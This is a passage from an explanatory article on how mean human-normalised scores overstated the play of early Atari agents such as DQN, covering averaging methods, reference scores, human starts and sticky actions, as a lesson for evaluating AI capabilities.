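# How average scores overstated early Atari-playing agents, and what this teaches about testing AI for dangerous capabilities

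## The Atari games as a test of general ability

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console released in 1977. Since 2013, artificial intelligence researchers have used its games to test learning agents. An agent is any program that observes, acts and receives a score. Researchers trained agents on dozens of games, compared each score with a human player's, and usually summarized the comparisons as a single percentage. They used these percentages to report "human-level" and later "superhuman" play by agents that still scored no points on some of the games.

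AI developers now use the same kind of summary in higher-stakes tests. To judge whether a system could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, they give it a set of tasks and often report a headline number. The Atari results are useful for studying what such a number can leave out, because the scores for each game are public and researchers have spent a decade analyzing them.

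### Why researchers chose Atari

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) proposed Atari games as a test of "general competency", meaning skill across many tasks without tailoring to any one of them. A program that plays only chess lacks this. The paper set three conditions for the tasks: they had to be varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems met in practice, and made by an independent party. Bellemare and colleagues complained that in most competitions at the time, researchers had written the tasks themselves, so the tasks reflected what they were already working on. The Atari games met all three conditions. There were over 500 of them, including shooters, sports, puzzles and adventures, and commercial studios had made them to challenge human players. The games are also tiny by modern standards. The console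 has 128 bytes of working memory, and an ordinary computer can run a game at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times its normal speed.

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), described in a 2013 journal paper, is the software that connects an agent to these games. It runs on Stella, a program that imitates the console. The agent sends ALE one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, with or without the button), Stella advances the game, and ALE returns the new screen, any change in the score, and a signal if the game is over. Hundreds of research papers have used ALE. Castro (2025) writes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that many researchers now consider it "saturated" because further gains in score have become hard to find.

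### How an agent learns a game

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of being shown what to do. It receives an observation (here, the screen), picks an action, and gets a reward, which in these games is the change in score. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and a training run is one complete course of learning from scratch, over many episodes. The games are entirely deterministic, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation for ALE, but the agent starts from random settings and explores partly at random, so two runs of the same code produce different policies.

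Reward is only a stand-in for playing well. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) warns that in some games an agent can get the highest score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a person would consider the point of the game.

Most of the early claims were based on an agent called the deep Q-network, or DQN. It uses a neural network that takes in the last four screens, shrunk and converted to grey, and estimates for each possible action the total reward to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Distant rewards count for a little less than near ones. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one so that it tries moves it would otherwise never make. It stores past moments, each consisting of a screen, the action taken, the reward and the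 next screen. The training program repeatedly draws a random batch from that store and adjusts the network so that its estimate for the action taken moves towards a target, *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*). Here *r* is the reward received, max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the network's highest estimate for any action *a′* on the next screen *s′*, and γ is a discount slightly below one. The estimates are worthless at first, but the targets include real rewards, and over millions of frames the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the points those moves led to.

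Researchers trained a separate network for every game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) describes the goal as a single algorithm with fixed settings that could learn "each of the games separately". The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that a network trained for one game could not play another well. The learning method was general in the sense that the same code could produce a Pong player or a Breakout player, depending on which game it was trained on. This was a real advance on methods that needed hand-made descriptions of the screen. But "DQN plays dozens of games" describes dozens of separate networks, none of which could pick up a second game the way a child can.

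### From game points to percentages

A good score is about 20 in Pong and many thousands in Seaquest, so raw points do not average sensibly. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the score of a program that presses buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a reference player. In Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, which describes the best-known DQN results, that player is a professional games tester. Random play counts as 0% and the tester's play as 100%.

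In Boxing, for example, two fighters trade punches, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. Random play scored 0.1, the human tester 4.3 and DQN 71.83, according to van Hasselt and colleagues' score table. DQN's normalized score is therefore (71.83 − 0.1) / (4.3 − 0.1), or about 1,708%.

DQN clearly boxed better than the tester, but its percentage is so high largely because the tester scored only 4.2 points more than random button-pressing. Each further point therefore adds about 24 percentage points. *Atari-5* (2022) gives reference scores of 12.1 for the human and 0.05 for random play, which lower the same DQN result to about 596%. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the gap is only 3.1 points, and van Hasselt and colleagues' improved version of DQN went from 17% to 397% by scoring about 12 more points.

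The formula can also give a meaningless result if the human reference scores below random play. The human in Bellemare and colleagues' tests was a beginner who had never played an Atari game and who averaged −2 at Boxing, where random play averaged −1. Using that person as the reference makes the denominator negative, so the researchers' best learning agent, which scored 44, would come out at −4,500%. Bellemare and colleagues did not normalise to the beginner. They were also wary of human references in general, because people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge to a game that an agent lacks at the start.

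### Four ways to average

Even with percentages in hand, 50 of them make an unwieldy result, so researchers compute an aggregate, one number from many. Four matter here.

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of games.
- The median is the middle score when all are in order, or the average of the middle two.
- The capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100% before averaging. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, who used it to compare agents, also count anything below zero as zero.
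- The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of scores and averages what remains. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend it, and pool every training run on every game before making the cut.

Here is how they behave on five invented games. The IQM column leaves out the highest and lowest scores, because a quarter of five is 1.25, which rounds down to one.

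| Scores on five games (%) | Mean | Median | Capped mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 | 90 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| One huge success: 70, 80, 90, 100, 1,700 | 408 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| One total failure: 0, 80, 90, 100, 110 | 76 | 90 | 74 | 90 |
| Both: 0, 80, 90, 100, 1,700 | 394 | 90 | 74 | 90 |
| A second failure: 0, 0, 90, 100, 1,700 | 378 | 90 | 58 | 63 |

A spectacular score on one game raises the mean from 90% to 408%, although the agent plays the other four exactly as before. When the agent also fails one game completely, the mean is still 394%, which would not alert a reader to the failure. The median is 90% in every row, even when two of the five games score zero. Agarwal and colleagues criticize the median because it can stay the same when an agent scores zero on nearly half the games, while the IQM falls sharply. But an agent's worst quarter of scores can fall to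 zero without changing the IQM, as the single failure in the table shows. Only the capped mean counts every failure in full and prevents high scores on other games from offsetting it. However, it cannot distinguish between two agents that both beat the human on every game.

This happens with real agents too. In its 2015 test on 49 games, DQN had a mean score of 241% and a median of 93.5%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared six later agents on 57 games, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. MuZero had the highest mean of the six (5,662%) and the highest median (2,382%), but the lowest capped mean (89.9%). It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider and did no better than random play on Venture.

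The choice of games matters as much as the choice of average. Castro used the same average, the IQM, to compare DQN with a successor called Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games. Which agent ranked higher could depend on the subset.

### The first results

Bellemare and colleagues published the first set of benchmark scores along with the software. They tuned their agents on five training games, then fixed the settings and ran the agents on 50 test games drawn at random from a list of 123 that met their criteria. The agents used an older reinforcement learning algorithm with five hand-designed ways of describing the state of the game. In 40 of the 55 games, at least one learning agent beat the simple baselines, such as playing at random or holding down one action. In a few others, including Tennis, the best policy was in effect to refuse to play and so lose no points.

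Splitting the games into training and test sets showed that one of the five designs, DISCO, did reasonably well on the games its makers had tuned it on but much worse on unseen ones. These first results also showed how averages can mislead. A design called LSH had a dramatically higher mean score than the rest, but its entire lead came from one game, Zaxxon, where it scored 3,365 points and the best baseline scored 2.

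Later researchers kept using the games but followed the split less strictly. Machado and colleagues found that some chose their settings using the entire suite, and some tuned them separately for each game. Either practice weakens a claim of generality, because the agent is then tested only on games its designers have already adjusted it for.

In December 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on seven games with the same network design and nearly the same settings. The one exception was Space Invaders, where the agent chose an action every third frame instead of every fourth, because the blinking lasers were invisible at every fourth frame. Each network learned from 10 million frames, at least 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed. The human score used for comparison is an expert player's median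 after about two hours on each game.

The last column below applies the human-normalised formula to their scores.

| Game | Random | Human expert | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
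| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

DQN beat every earlier method on six of the seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where an evolutionary method scored 1,720 points in its best game and DQN scored 1,075 in its best. DQN beat the human expert on three games: Breakout, Pong and Enduro. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that it was far from human performance on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and said this was because those games need a strategy that extends over a long time.

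How DQN compares with humans at Seaquest depends on the human. A beginner tested by Bellemare and colleagues averaged 156 points, and an expert in a separate test scored 28,010. DQN scored 1,705, about eleven times the beginner's score and 6% of the expert's. The comparison is rough because the two tests did not share all their rules.

Mnih and colleagues listed the seven results without averaging them. The normalised scores above have a mean of 143%, an IQM of 87% (leaving out one game at each end), a capped mean of 54% and a median of 53%. Only the uncapped mean puts DQN ahead of the expert, and Breakout alone contributes 56% of the sum of the seven scores.

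## The 2015 deep Q-network result, game by game

In February 2015, *Nature* published a much larger test of DQN. DeepMind had now trained it on 49 games, with 200 million frames of play on each instead of 10 million. The team wrote that DQN had reached a level "comparable to that of a professional human games tester" across the set. By "comparable" they meant a human-normalised score above 75%, which DQN achieved on 29 of the 49 games.

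Six of those 29 scores are between 75% and 100%, so DQN matched or beat the tester on 23 games, slightly less than half of the games tested.

### How DeepMind ran the test

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) describe the protocol in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they reused it for a later version of DQN. Each trained network played 30 episodes of its own game. An episode began with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30, so that the agent did not always face the same opening. It ended when the game ended or after five minutes. The reported score is the average of the 30 episodes. They also tested each network periodically during training and used the best version, which was not always the last, for the final evaluation.

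The human tester practised each game for about two hours. The agent trained on 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second, which took 12 to 14 days per game on one graphics processor. But as Google Research pointed out, a person starting Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. The percentages therefore compare skill at the end of training, not how quickly a person and the agent learn.

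The tester also set a different baseline from the 2013 paper's expert, scoring lower on five of that paper's seven games. The gap is proportionally largest in Space Invaders, where the expert scored 3,690 and the tester 1,652. DQN's 2015 score of 1,976 is 121% against the tester, but would be about 52% against the expert. Differences in the rules the two papers used to measure human play may explain part of the gap.

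The team chose DQN's settings, such as its learning rate, by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), then used the same settings for all 49. DQN did almost as well on the 44 games left out of the search, passing 75% on 25 of them (57%), compared with 29 of the full 49 (59%). Tuning on five games therefore does not seem to have inflated the overall result much. DQN reached only 26% on Seaquest, even though it was one of the five.

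### Four averages of the same 49 scores

Van Hasselt and colleagues, also at DeepMind, published DQN's score on every game along with its mean and median, so anyone can compute the other two aggregates. Capping each game at 100% gives a mean of 72%. The interquartile mean, which here covers the middle 25 games, is 102%.

| Aggregate of DQN's 49 scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 241% |
| Interquartile mean | 102% |
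| Median | 93.5% |
| Capped mean | 72% |

A reader who saw only the first row would think DQN played more than twice as well as the tester, while the last row alone would suggest it fell well short.

The mean is so high because of three games. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout make up 47% of the sum of the 49 percentages, and the mean of the other 46 games is 136%. In Breakout, DQN really did play far better than the tester, scoring 401 points to 32. In Video Pinball, random button-pressing scored 16,257 points and the tester, after two hours' practice, scored 17,298, only 6% more. DQN scored 42,684, about two and a half times the tester's points, but this becomes 2,539% once normalised, for the same reason as in Boxing. If the tester had scored 6% higher, DQN's percentage on this game would have halved, and the mean over all 49 games would have dropped from 241% to 215%.

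The median is DQN's score on a single game, Fishing Derby, in which two anglers compete and the score is the player's catch minus the opponent's. DQN averaged −0.8 and the tester 5.5, while random play averaged −91.7, so DQN gets 93.5%. Twenty-four games have higher scores and 24 have lower ones. If DQN had learned nothing on the 24 lower games and scored 0% on each, the median would still be 93.5%. The mean would fall only slightly, from 241% to 220%, while the capped mean would fall from 72% to 51%.

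The interquartile mean leaves out the games a sceptic would ask about here, though it is normally a sensible compromise. It discards the twelve lowest scores, which run from Amidar at 44% down to Montezuma's Revenge at zero.

### Strong and weak games

The table below shows DQN's five best games, its median game and its seven worst, based on the scores that van Hasselt and colleagues list. The seven worst account for almost half the gap between the capped mean and 100%.

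| Game | Random | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401 | 1,327% |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 57,997 | 598% |
| Robotank | 2.2 | 11.9 | 51.6 | 509% |
| Fishing Derby | −91.7 | 5.5 | −0.8 | 93.5% |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 154.8 | 42.4 | 14.7% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13.0% |
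| Asteroids | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7.3% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6.2% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 2,672 | 307 | 5.3% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN's five best games reward fast reactions, and they give rewards often. In Boxing the player scores by landing a punch, in Breakout by hitting a brick, and in Star Gunner and Robotank by shooting whatever appears. Points usually arrive within seconds of the action that earned them. DQN picks a new action 15 times a second and never tires, so it has a natural advantage over human players.

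Its learning rule also favours quick rewards. The discount γ is 0.99 per decision, and the agent makes 15 decisions a second, so a point five seconds away counts for 47% of an immediate point, and a point thirty seconds away counts for about 1%. The agent's input is the last four screens, which cover roughly a quarter of a second, and it has no other memory of the episode.

Several of the weak games need more than that. In Private Eye, a detective drives around a city to find stolen objects and return them to their owners. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo and then has to get inside it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get through a long series of ladders and traps to earn any points, and random play almost never does. Volodymyr Mnih, the paper's first author, gave reporters a similar explanation, saying that DQN's way of learning, which starts from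 random key presses, fails in some games (Jacobson, 2015, *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*). He gave Ms. Pac-Man as an example of a game that needs planning and foresight.

Planning does not explain all the failures, though. DQN reached only 7% on Asteroids, a shooting game with frequent rewards, much like the ones it was good at. It also did poorly at Bowling, which gives points for each ball. DQN could learn games in which random play scored zero, and it roughly equalled the tester at two of them, Freeway and Enduro.

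Another possible cause is that the training program limited every reward to between −1 and 1. Points vary hugely between games, and this limit allowed the same settings to be used for all of them. But it also meant that the agent received the same reward for gaining 10 points as for gaining 1,000. In Bowling, knocking down one pin was worth as much as knocking down nine, and in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a dot was worth as much as eating a ghost. The agent therefore had little reason to aim for more points at a time, although the final evaluation counted the full points. This fits the low scores in both games, but the 2015 results cannot confirm it because they include no version of DQN trained without the limit.

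### How two successors raised the averages

DeepMind soon developed two improved versions of DQN and published scores for both on the same 49 games, with no-op starts and the five-minute limit. Gorila, built by Nair and colleagues, runs the DQN method on many machines, with 100 copies of the agent playing in parallel. Double DQN, from van Hasselt and colleagues, corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards. The medians and means below are as published, and the other columns are calculated from the scores for each game.

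| Agent | Mean | Median | Game that sets the median | Capped mean | Games at 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 241% | 93.5% | Fishing Derby | 72% | 23 |
| Gorila | 495% | 96% | Assault | 75% | 24 |
| Double DQN | 330% | 115% | Tutankham | 77% | 31 |

Gorila's mean score is twice DQN's, but 89% of the increase comes from Video Pinball, where Gorila reached 13,577%. Gorila beat the tester on only one more game than DQN did, and it scored lower than DQN on 18 of the 49 games. Its median is slightly higher than DQN's, but its median game is Assault, where it scored 96% and DQN scored 246%.

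Double DQN was a broader improvement, since it reached the tester's level on eight more games. But Video Pinball accounts for 60% of the rise in its mean, and of DQN's seven worst games, only Bowling and Ms. Pac-Man improved. Montezuma's Revenge stayed at zero. Private Eye fell from 2.5% to 0.9%, Frostbite from 6.2% to 4.1%, Asteroids from 7.3% to 1.7%, and Gravitar from 5.3% to slightly below random play. All three aggregates, including the capped mean, still rose because gains in the middle of the list outweighed these losses.

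### What "human-level" came to mean

The Nature team reported the failures openly. They published every game's score in one chart, which runs from Video Pinball at the top to Montezuma's Revenge at the bottom, and named Montezuma's Revenge as an example of a game that no existing agent could handle. Their strongest claim was that DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, a comparison that did not involve humans. In *Learning to see and act*, a commentary in the same issue, Schölkopf singled out how little the designers had adapted the system to each game.

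The paper's title, however, refers to "human-level control" without mentioning the 75% threshold or the 29 games. In *HAL wins*, an Associated Press report of February 25, 2015, Borenstein (2015) told many readers that the program "did better than humans in 29 out of 49 games". The correct number is 23. Borenstein also wrote that DQN did 26 times better at video pinball, which looks like a misreading of the normalised score, since DQN scored about 2.5 times as many points as the tester. The report described a strategy in Seaquest that the scientists had never considered, but did not mention that DQN scored about a quarter of the tester's points in that game.

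The journal's own news service made a similar mistake a day later. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, wrote that DQN became skilled enough to beat a professional in more than half of the games. Science News' *Artificial intelligence conquers Space Invaders, Pong, Q*bert* was more careful and gave both the 29 games and the 75% threshold. The looser reports still included some important limits. Borenstein mentioned the trouble with Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge, and quoted DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who said that DQN was in some ways less smart than a toddler because it could not carry what it learned from one situation to another.

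DeepMind's own researchers also blurred the threshold. Nair and colleagues write in their introduction that Gorila "outperformed human professional on 25 games". In their results section, 25 is the number of games on which Gorila reached at least 75% of the human score, in a different test that started from points in a person's game. Gorila outscored the person on 19. A year later, Silver (2016) applied the stricter standard to the original result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a post on DeepMind's website, and put DQN at human level in "almost half" of the games. He wrote in the same post that DeepMind's newer agents had reached human level in almost all of them.

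## The same games with new starting points and random delays

DQN's 2015 scores came from games that opened almost the same way each time. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers tested DQN and its successors on the same games from unfamiliar starting points, or with small random delays between the joystick and the game. DQN's median score fell by half in the test with new starting points, while the delays barely affected it. These results are compatible because the tests measured different things.

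### Games that never vary

The Atari 2600 has no built-in source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, describe how programmers worked around this. A typical game stepped through a fixed series of pseudo-random numbers, one per frame, starting at the title screen. People waited different lengths of time before starting to play, so play began at a different point in the series each time.

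In the original ALE, every episode of a game began in the same state, and in almost every game the agent's actions alone determined what happened next. An agent that had once found a sequence of moves worth 5,000 points could repeat it without using the screen and score the same again. A high score therefore did not show whether the agent had learned to respond to the game or had only memorised a list of moves.

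### The Brute

Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a 2015 update to their ALE paper, with a program they called the Brute. It stores every episode it has played in a branching tree. Each point in the tree stands for one exact history of play, and each branch is an action the program has tried there. For every action it keeps a value:

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max *Q*(*h′*, *b*)

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action, *r* is the reward that followed, and max *Q*(*h′*, *b*) is the highest value of any action *b* the program has tried from the next point, *h′*. An action's value is the most points the program has ever collected after taking it from that point. Because the game never varies, trying an action once is enough to know what it does.

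After each episode, the Brute updates the value of each move it made, working backwards from the last. In the next episode it takes the highest-valued move at each point, apart from an occasional random one, so it mostly replays its best game so far. If a random move leads to more points, it replays the new sequence instead.

The formula resembles DQN's learning target, but the Brute treats every history as unrelated to every other, so it cannot apply what it learns on one screen to similar screens, as DQN can. Even so, Machado and colleagues report that under an early test protocol it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

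### One hundred new starting points

Each episode of the 2015 test opened with a random wait, known as a no-op start. It lasted two seconds at most, so the agent still met a familiar opening. Later that year, Nair and colleagues introduced a harder test called human starts. For each game, they picked 100 random moments from a professional player's session and had the trained agent take over from there. The agent played until the game ended or 30 minutes had passed, including the time the person had already played. Only points the agent earned itself counted.

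The table compares DQN's results in the two tests. Van Hasselt and colleagues published the means and medians, and the other rows are recalculated from Nair and colleagues' scores for each game. The capped mean counts scores below random play as zero.

| DQN on 49 games | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 241% | 122% |
| Interquartile mean | 102% | 52% |
| Median | 93.5% | 47.5% |
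| Capped mean | 72% | 51% |
| Games at 75% or more | 29 | 19 |
| Games at 100% or more | 23 | 14 |

By DeepMind's 75% standard, DQN was comparable to a professional on 39% of the games, down from 59%. Its percentage fell on 43 of the 49 games. On seven games, including Asterix, Wizard of Wor and Private Eye, it scored less than random button-pressing from the same starting points, which had not happened on any game with no-op starts.

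The test with new starting points also raised the time limit from five minutes to 30 and used new human and random scores to calculate the percentages. The raw scores show how much these changes could matter. Each cell below gives the no-op result first and the human-starts result second.

| Game | DQN's points | Human's points | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 → 125 | 8,503 → 7,536 | 70% → −0.5% |
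| Zaxxon | 4,977 → 831 | 9,173 → 8,443 | 54% → 4% |
| Tutankham | 187 → 32 | 168 → 138 | 112% → 16% |
| Beam Rider | 6,846 → 8,672 | 5,775 → 14,961 | 120% → 57% |
| Assault | 3,359 → 3,332 | 1,496 → 629 | 246% → 685% |
| Robotank | 51.6 → 58.5 | 11.9 → 8.9 | 509% → 863% |

In Asterix, Zaxxon and Tutankham, DQN lost more than 80% of its points while the human score changed by less than a fifth, so it did play much worse. In Beam Rider, it scored more points than before, and its percentage halved only because the human score was 2.6 times higher. In Assault, its points hardly changed, but its percentage nearly tripled because the human score dropped by more than half.

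Normalising DQN's points from the human-starts test with the original human and random scores helps separate these effects. DQN then reaches 75% on 23 games, and its median is 52%. The new reference scores therefore account for four of the ten games that DQN lost from the 75% group, but for very little of the fall in the median. The longer time limit is also an unlikely cause, because extra time can only add points in most games, yet DQN's points fell on more than 40.

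Starting partway through a game could explain some of the fall in scores, since fewer points may be left to win. Machado and colleagues give the example of Pong, where a player can score 21 points in a full game but not from a late starting point.

Chance in training may also have played a part, since DQN's 2015 scores came from a single training run on each game. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) lists scores for a different set of DQN networks, taken from another DeepMind paper. From human starts, the new Asterix network scored 3,170, compared with 125 for the original. The new networks' median over 57 games was 79% with no-op starts and 68% with human starts, a much smaller drop than the original networks had shown. Van Hasselt and colleagues also found DQN highly unstable on Asterix and Wizard of Wor, with scores that collapsed during training. The halved median is therefore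 solid evidence about the networks behind the *Nature* paper, but weaker evidence about DQN as a method.

### Whether later agents held up better

Van Hasselt and colleagues used human starts to test Double DQN, which they designed to correct DQN's inflated estimates. Its median score fell from 115% to 88.4%, a proportional drop about half as large as DQN's. A tuned version reached 116.7% from human starts. They concluded that Double DQN's solutions "do not exploit the determinism of the environments".

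The scores for each game only partly support this. Double DQN reached 75% on 34 games with no-op starts and on 25 with human starts, a drop of nine games, compared with ten for DQN. On Wizard of Wor it fell from 111% to below random play. The tuned version did better, reaching at least 75% on 31 games, but its test was easier because it made random moves only 0.1% of the time, compared with the standard 5%. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that each of their changes, including this one, improved the results.

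The tuned version's mean, 475%, is less reliable than its median. In the human-starts test of Video Pinball, the person scored 15,641 points, fewer than the 20,452 from random play. As with the beginner at Boxing, any agent that beats random play should therefore get a negative percentage. The published tables omit the minus sign and list the tuned Double DQN at 7,221% on this game, which contributes 147 of the 475 percentage points in the mean.

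Hessel and colleagues compared the two kinds of start for several agents on 57 games. They took the gap between the results as a sign of how far an agent has "over-fit to its own trajectories", or plays well mainly in situations its own play leads to. The tuned Double DQN's median fell from 117% to 110%. The median for Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, fell from 223% to 153%. Rainbow was the best agent in both tests, but it lost the largest share of its median, almost a third. The human reference differs between the tests here too, so the gap doesn't measure over-fitting alone.

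### Sticky actions

Human starts change only the beginning of an episode, and after that the game is as predictable as before. In 2017, Machado and colleagues proposed a rule that adds randomness throughout, called sticky actions. On every frame, the game either carries out the action the agent has just chosen or repeats the one it carried out on the frame before:

- action carried out = the agent's new choice, with probability 1 − ς
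- action carried out = the previous action again, with probability ς

The stickiness, ς, was set to 0.25, so a new button press takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19%, and two frames late 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

A person would hardly notice this delay, but it ruins a memorised sequence. If the sequence involves 50 changes of action, the chance that all 50 take effect on time is 0.75^50, or less than one in a million. After the first late action, the Brute is in a history it has probably never encountered, so it has no information about which action to take.

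Machado and colleagues tested this on five games. They trained each agent for 50 million frames without sticky actions, then trained it again from scratch with them. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of training. The third agent, Sarsa, is an older learning method that uses hand-designed descriptions of the screen.

| Game | Brute, without → with | DQN, without → with | Sarsa, without → with |
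|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 |

The Brute had the highest score of the three agents on Asterix and Space Invaders without delays, but random delays cut its scores to roughly the level of random play (210 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders in DeepMind's tables). DQN's score fell 11% on Asterix and changed by 3% or less on the other games. Sarsa's scores fell by up to a fifth.

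### Why DQN passed one test and struggled in the other

Machado and colleagues scored each agent under the same rule it had trained with, so DQN met the random delays from its first episode and had 50 million frames to adapt to them. The results in this table show that DQN can learn to play a game with random delays, but not that a network trained without delays would cope if someone added them later. The human-starts test did make a change of that sort, by placing finished networks in situations they had not trained for, so the two results do not contradict each other.

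Hausknecht and Stone's experiment shows how much this difference matters. They tested two sets of neural networks produced by an evolutionary method on 61 games with different kinds of randomness. One set had evolved on fully deterministic games, and the other on the same games with a random action on 0.5% of frames. When the game randomly repeated actions, much as it does with sticky actions, the networks from the deterministic games did far worse, while the others were hardly affected. The robustness of the networks evolved with randomness came with lower scores in games without any.

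DQN's poor results from human starts are more likely due to limited experience than to replaying a fixed sequence of moves, as the Brute did. It had probably learned to respond to the screen, but it responded well only in the kinds of situation that its own play produced, and a professional's game led to others. A fixed sequence would probably have failed even in the standard no-op test, where the agent makes a random move 5% of the time. Hausknecht and Stone found that a rate of 0.5% was enough to derail their memorising networks.

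### What each method can detect

Researchers have used at least five ways of adding variety to the games. The table draws mostly on Machado and colleagues' comparison of them.

| Method | What changes | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | The agent first waits for a random number of actions | Reliance on one fixed sequence of moves | Reliance on a separate sequence for each opening |
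| Human starts | Play begins at a point in a person's game | Poor play in unfamiliar situations | Memorised sequences, if the agent has trained from the same points |
| Random actions | A random move sometimes replaces the agent's choice | Reliance on exact sequences | Skill that needs precise control, because a random move can ruin good play |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | Reliance on exact timing | Reliance on instant reactions, because each new action still takes effect at once |
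| Sticky actions | The game sometimes repeats the previous action | Reliance on exact sequences or timing | Poor play in situations that the agent's own play never reaches |

No-op starts are the weakest of these. A wait of up to 30 actions gives only 31 possible openings, and a program like the Brute could learn a sequence for each. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, Machado and colleagues found that waiting at the start has no effect. But when Hausknecht and Stone tried much longer waits, of up to 499 "do nothing" actions, even the networks that had evolved with randomness did worse.

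Random actions are effective against memorisation but can hurt good players. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by hopping off the edge. An agent has no defence against a random hop. With sticky actions, it can protect itself by releasing the joystick before it lands, since the game is unlikely to keep repeating the old move for long.

Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions as the standard. They apply throughout the episode, never introduce a move the agent did not choose, and do not depend on a researcher's choice of starting points. But only human starts put an agent into situations that someone else's play created. A test that uses only sticky actions can expose a Brute and still miss the weakness that Nair and colleagues' scores revealed in DQN.

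### The other rules that changed in 2017

Machado and colleagues also recommended changes to rules that had nothing to do with randomness:

- **Lives.** In DQN's 2015 training, an episode ended whenever the agent lost a life, which taught it that dying is bad. Machado and colleagues wanted episodes to end only when the game is over, because the number of lives is extra information about a particular game. They also cited evidence that the signal can make an agent play worse.
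- **Actions.** DQN could choose only from the actions that do something in the game it was playing. Under the new rules every agent has all 18 joystick actions and must find out for itself which ones matter.
- **Tuning games.** Researchers should go back to Bellemare and colleagues' practice of choosing settings on a few training games only.
- **Amount of training.** Researchers should measure training in frames and not in episodes. In many games a good player survives longer, so an agent that learns quickly gets more practice from the same number of episodes.
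- **Reported score.** The score should be the average over the last 100 episodes of training, instead of a separate test of the best version of the network.

Machado and colleagues ran DQN on 60 games under these rules, with five training runs on each. They wrote that DQN and Sarsa did worse than in earlier results in only three games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. But their table shows that DQN also scored well below its 2015 results on other games. After 200 million frames, the same amount of training as in 2015, it averaged 1,486 points on Seaquest, down from 5,286 in the *Nature* paper. On Asterix it averaged 2,867, down from 6,012, and on Space Invaders 824, down from 1,976. Measured against the 2015 human reference, the Space Invaders result falls from 121% to 45%.

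Sticky actions are probably not the main reason, since they made almost no difference to DQN on Seaquest or Space Invaders in the five-game test. The new way of reporting scores, the loss of the life signal and the larger set of actions may all have contributed, and luck in the single 2015 run may have too. Machado and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time, so we cannot tell from their results how much each mattered.

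The 2017 rules remain in use. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared a new version of Double DQN with the old one on 57 games, using sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and episodes that end only when the game is over. They trained each agent five times on every game. Machado co-wrote both papers, so this doesn't show how widely other researchers follow the rules.

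## Montezuma's Revenge and the other games agents failed

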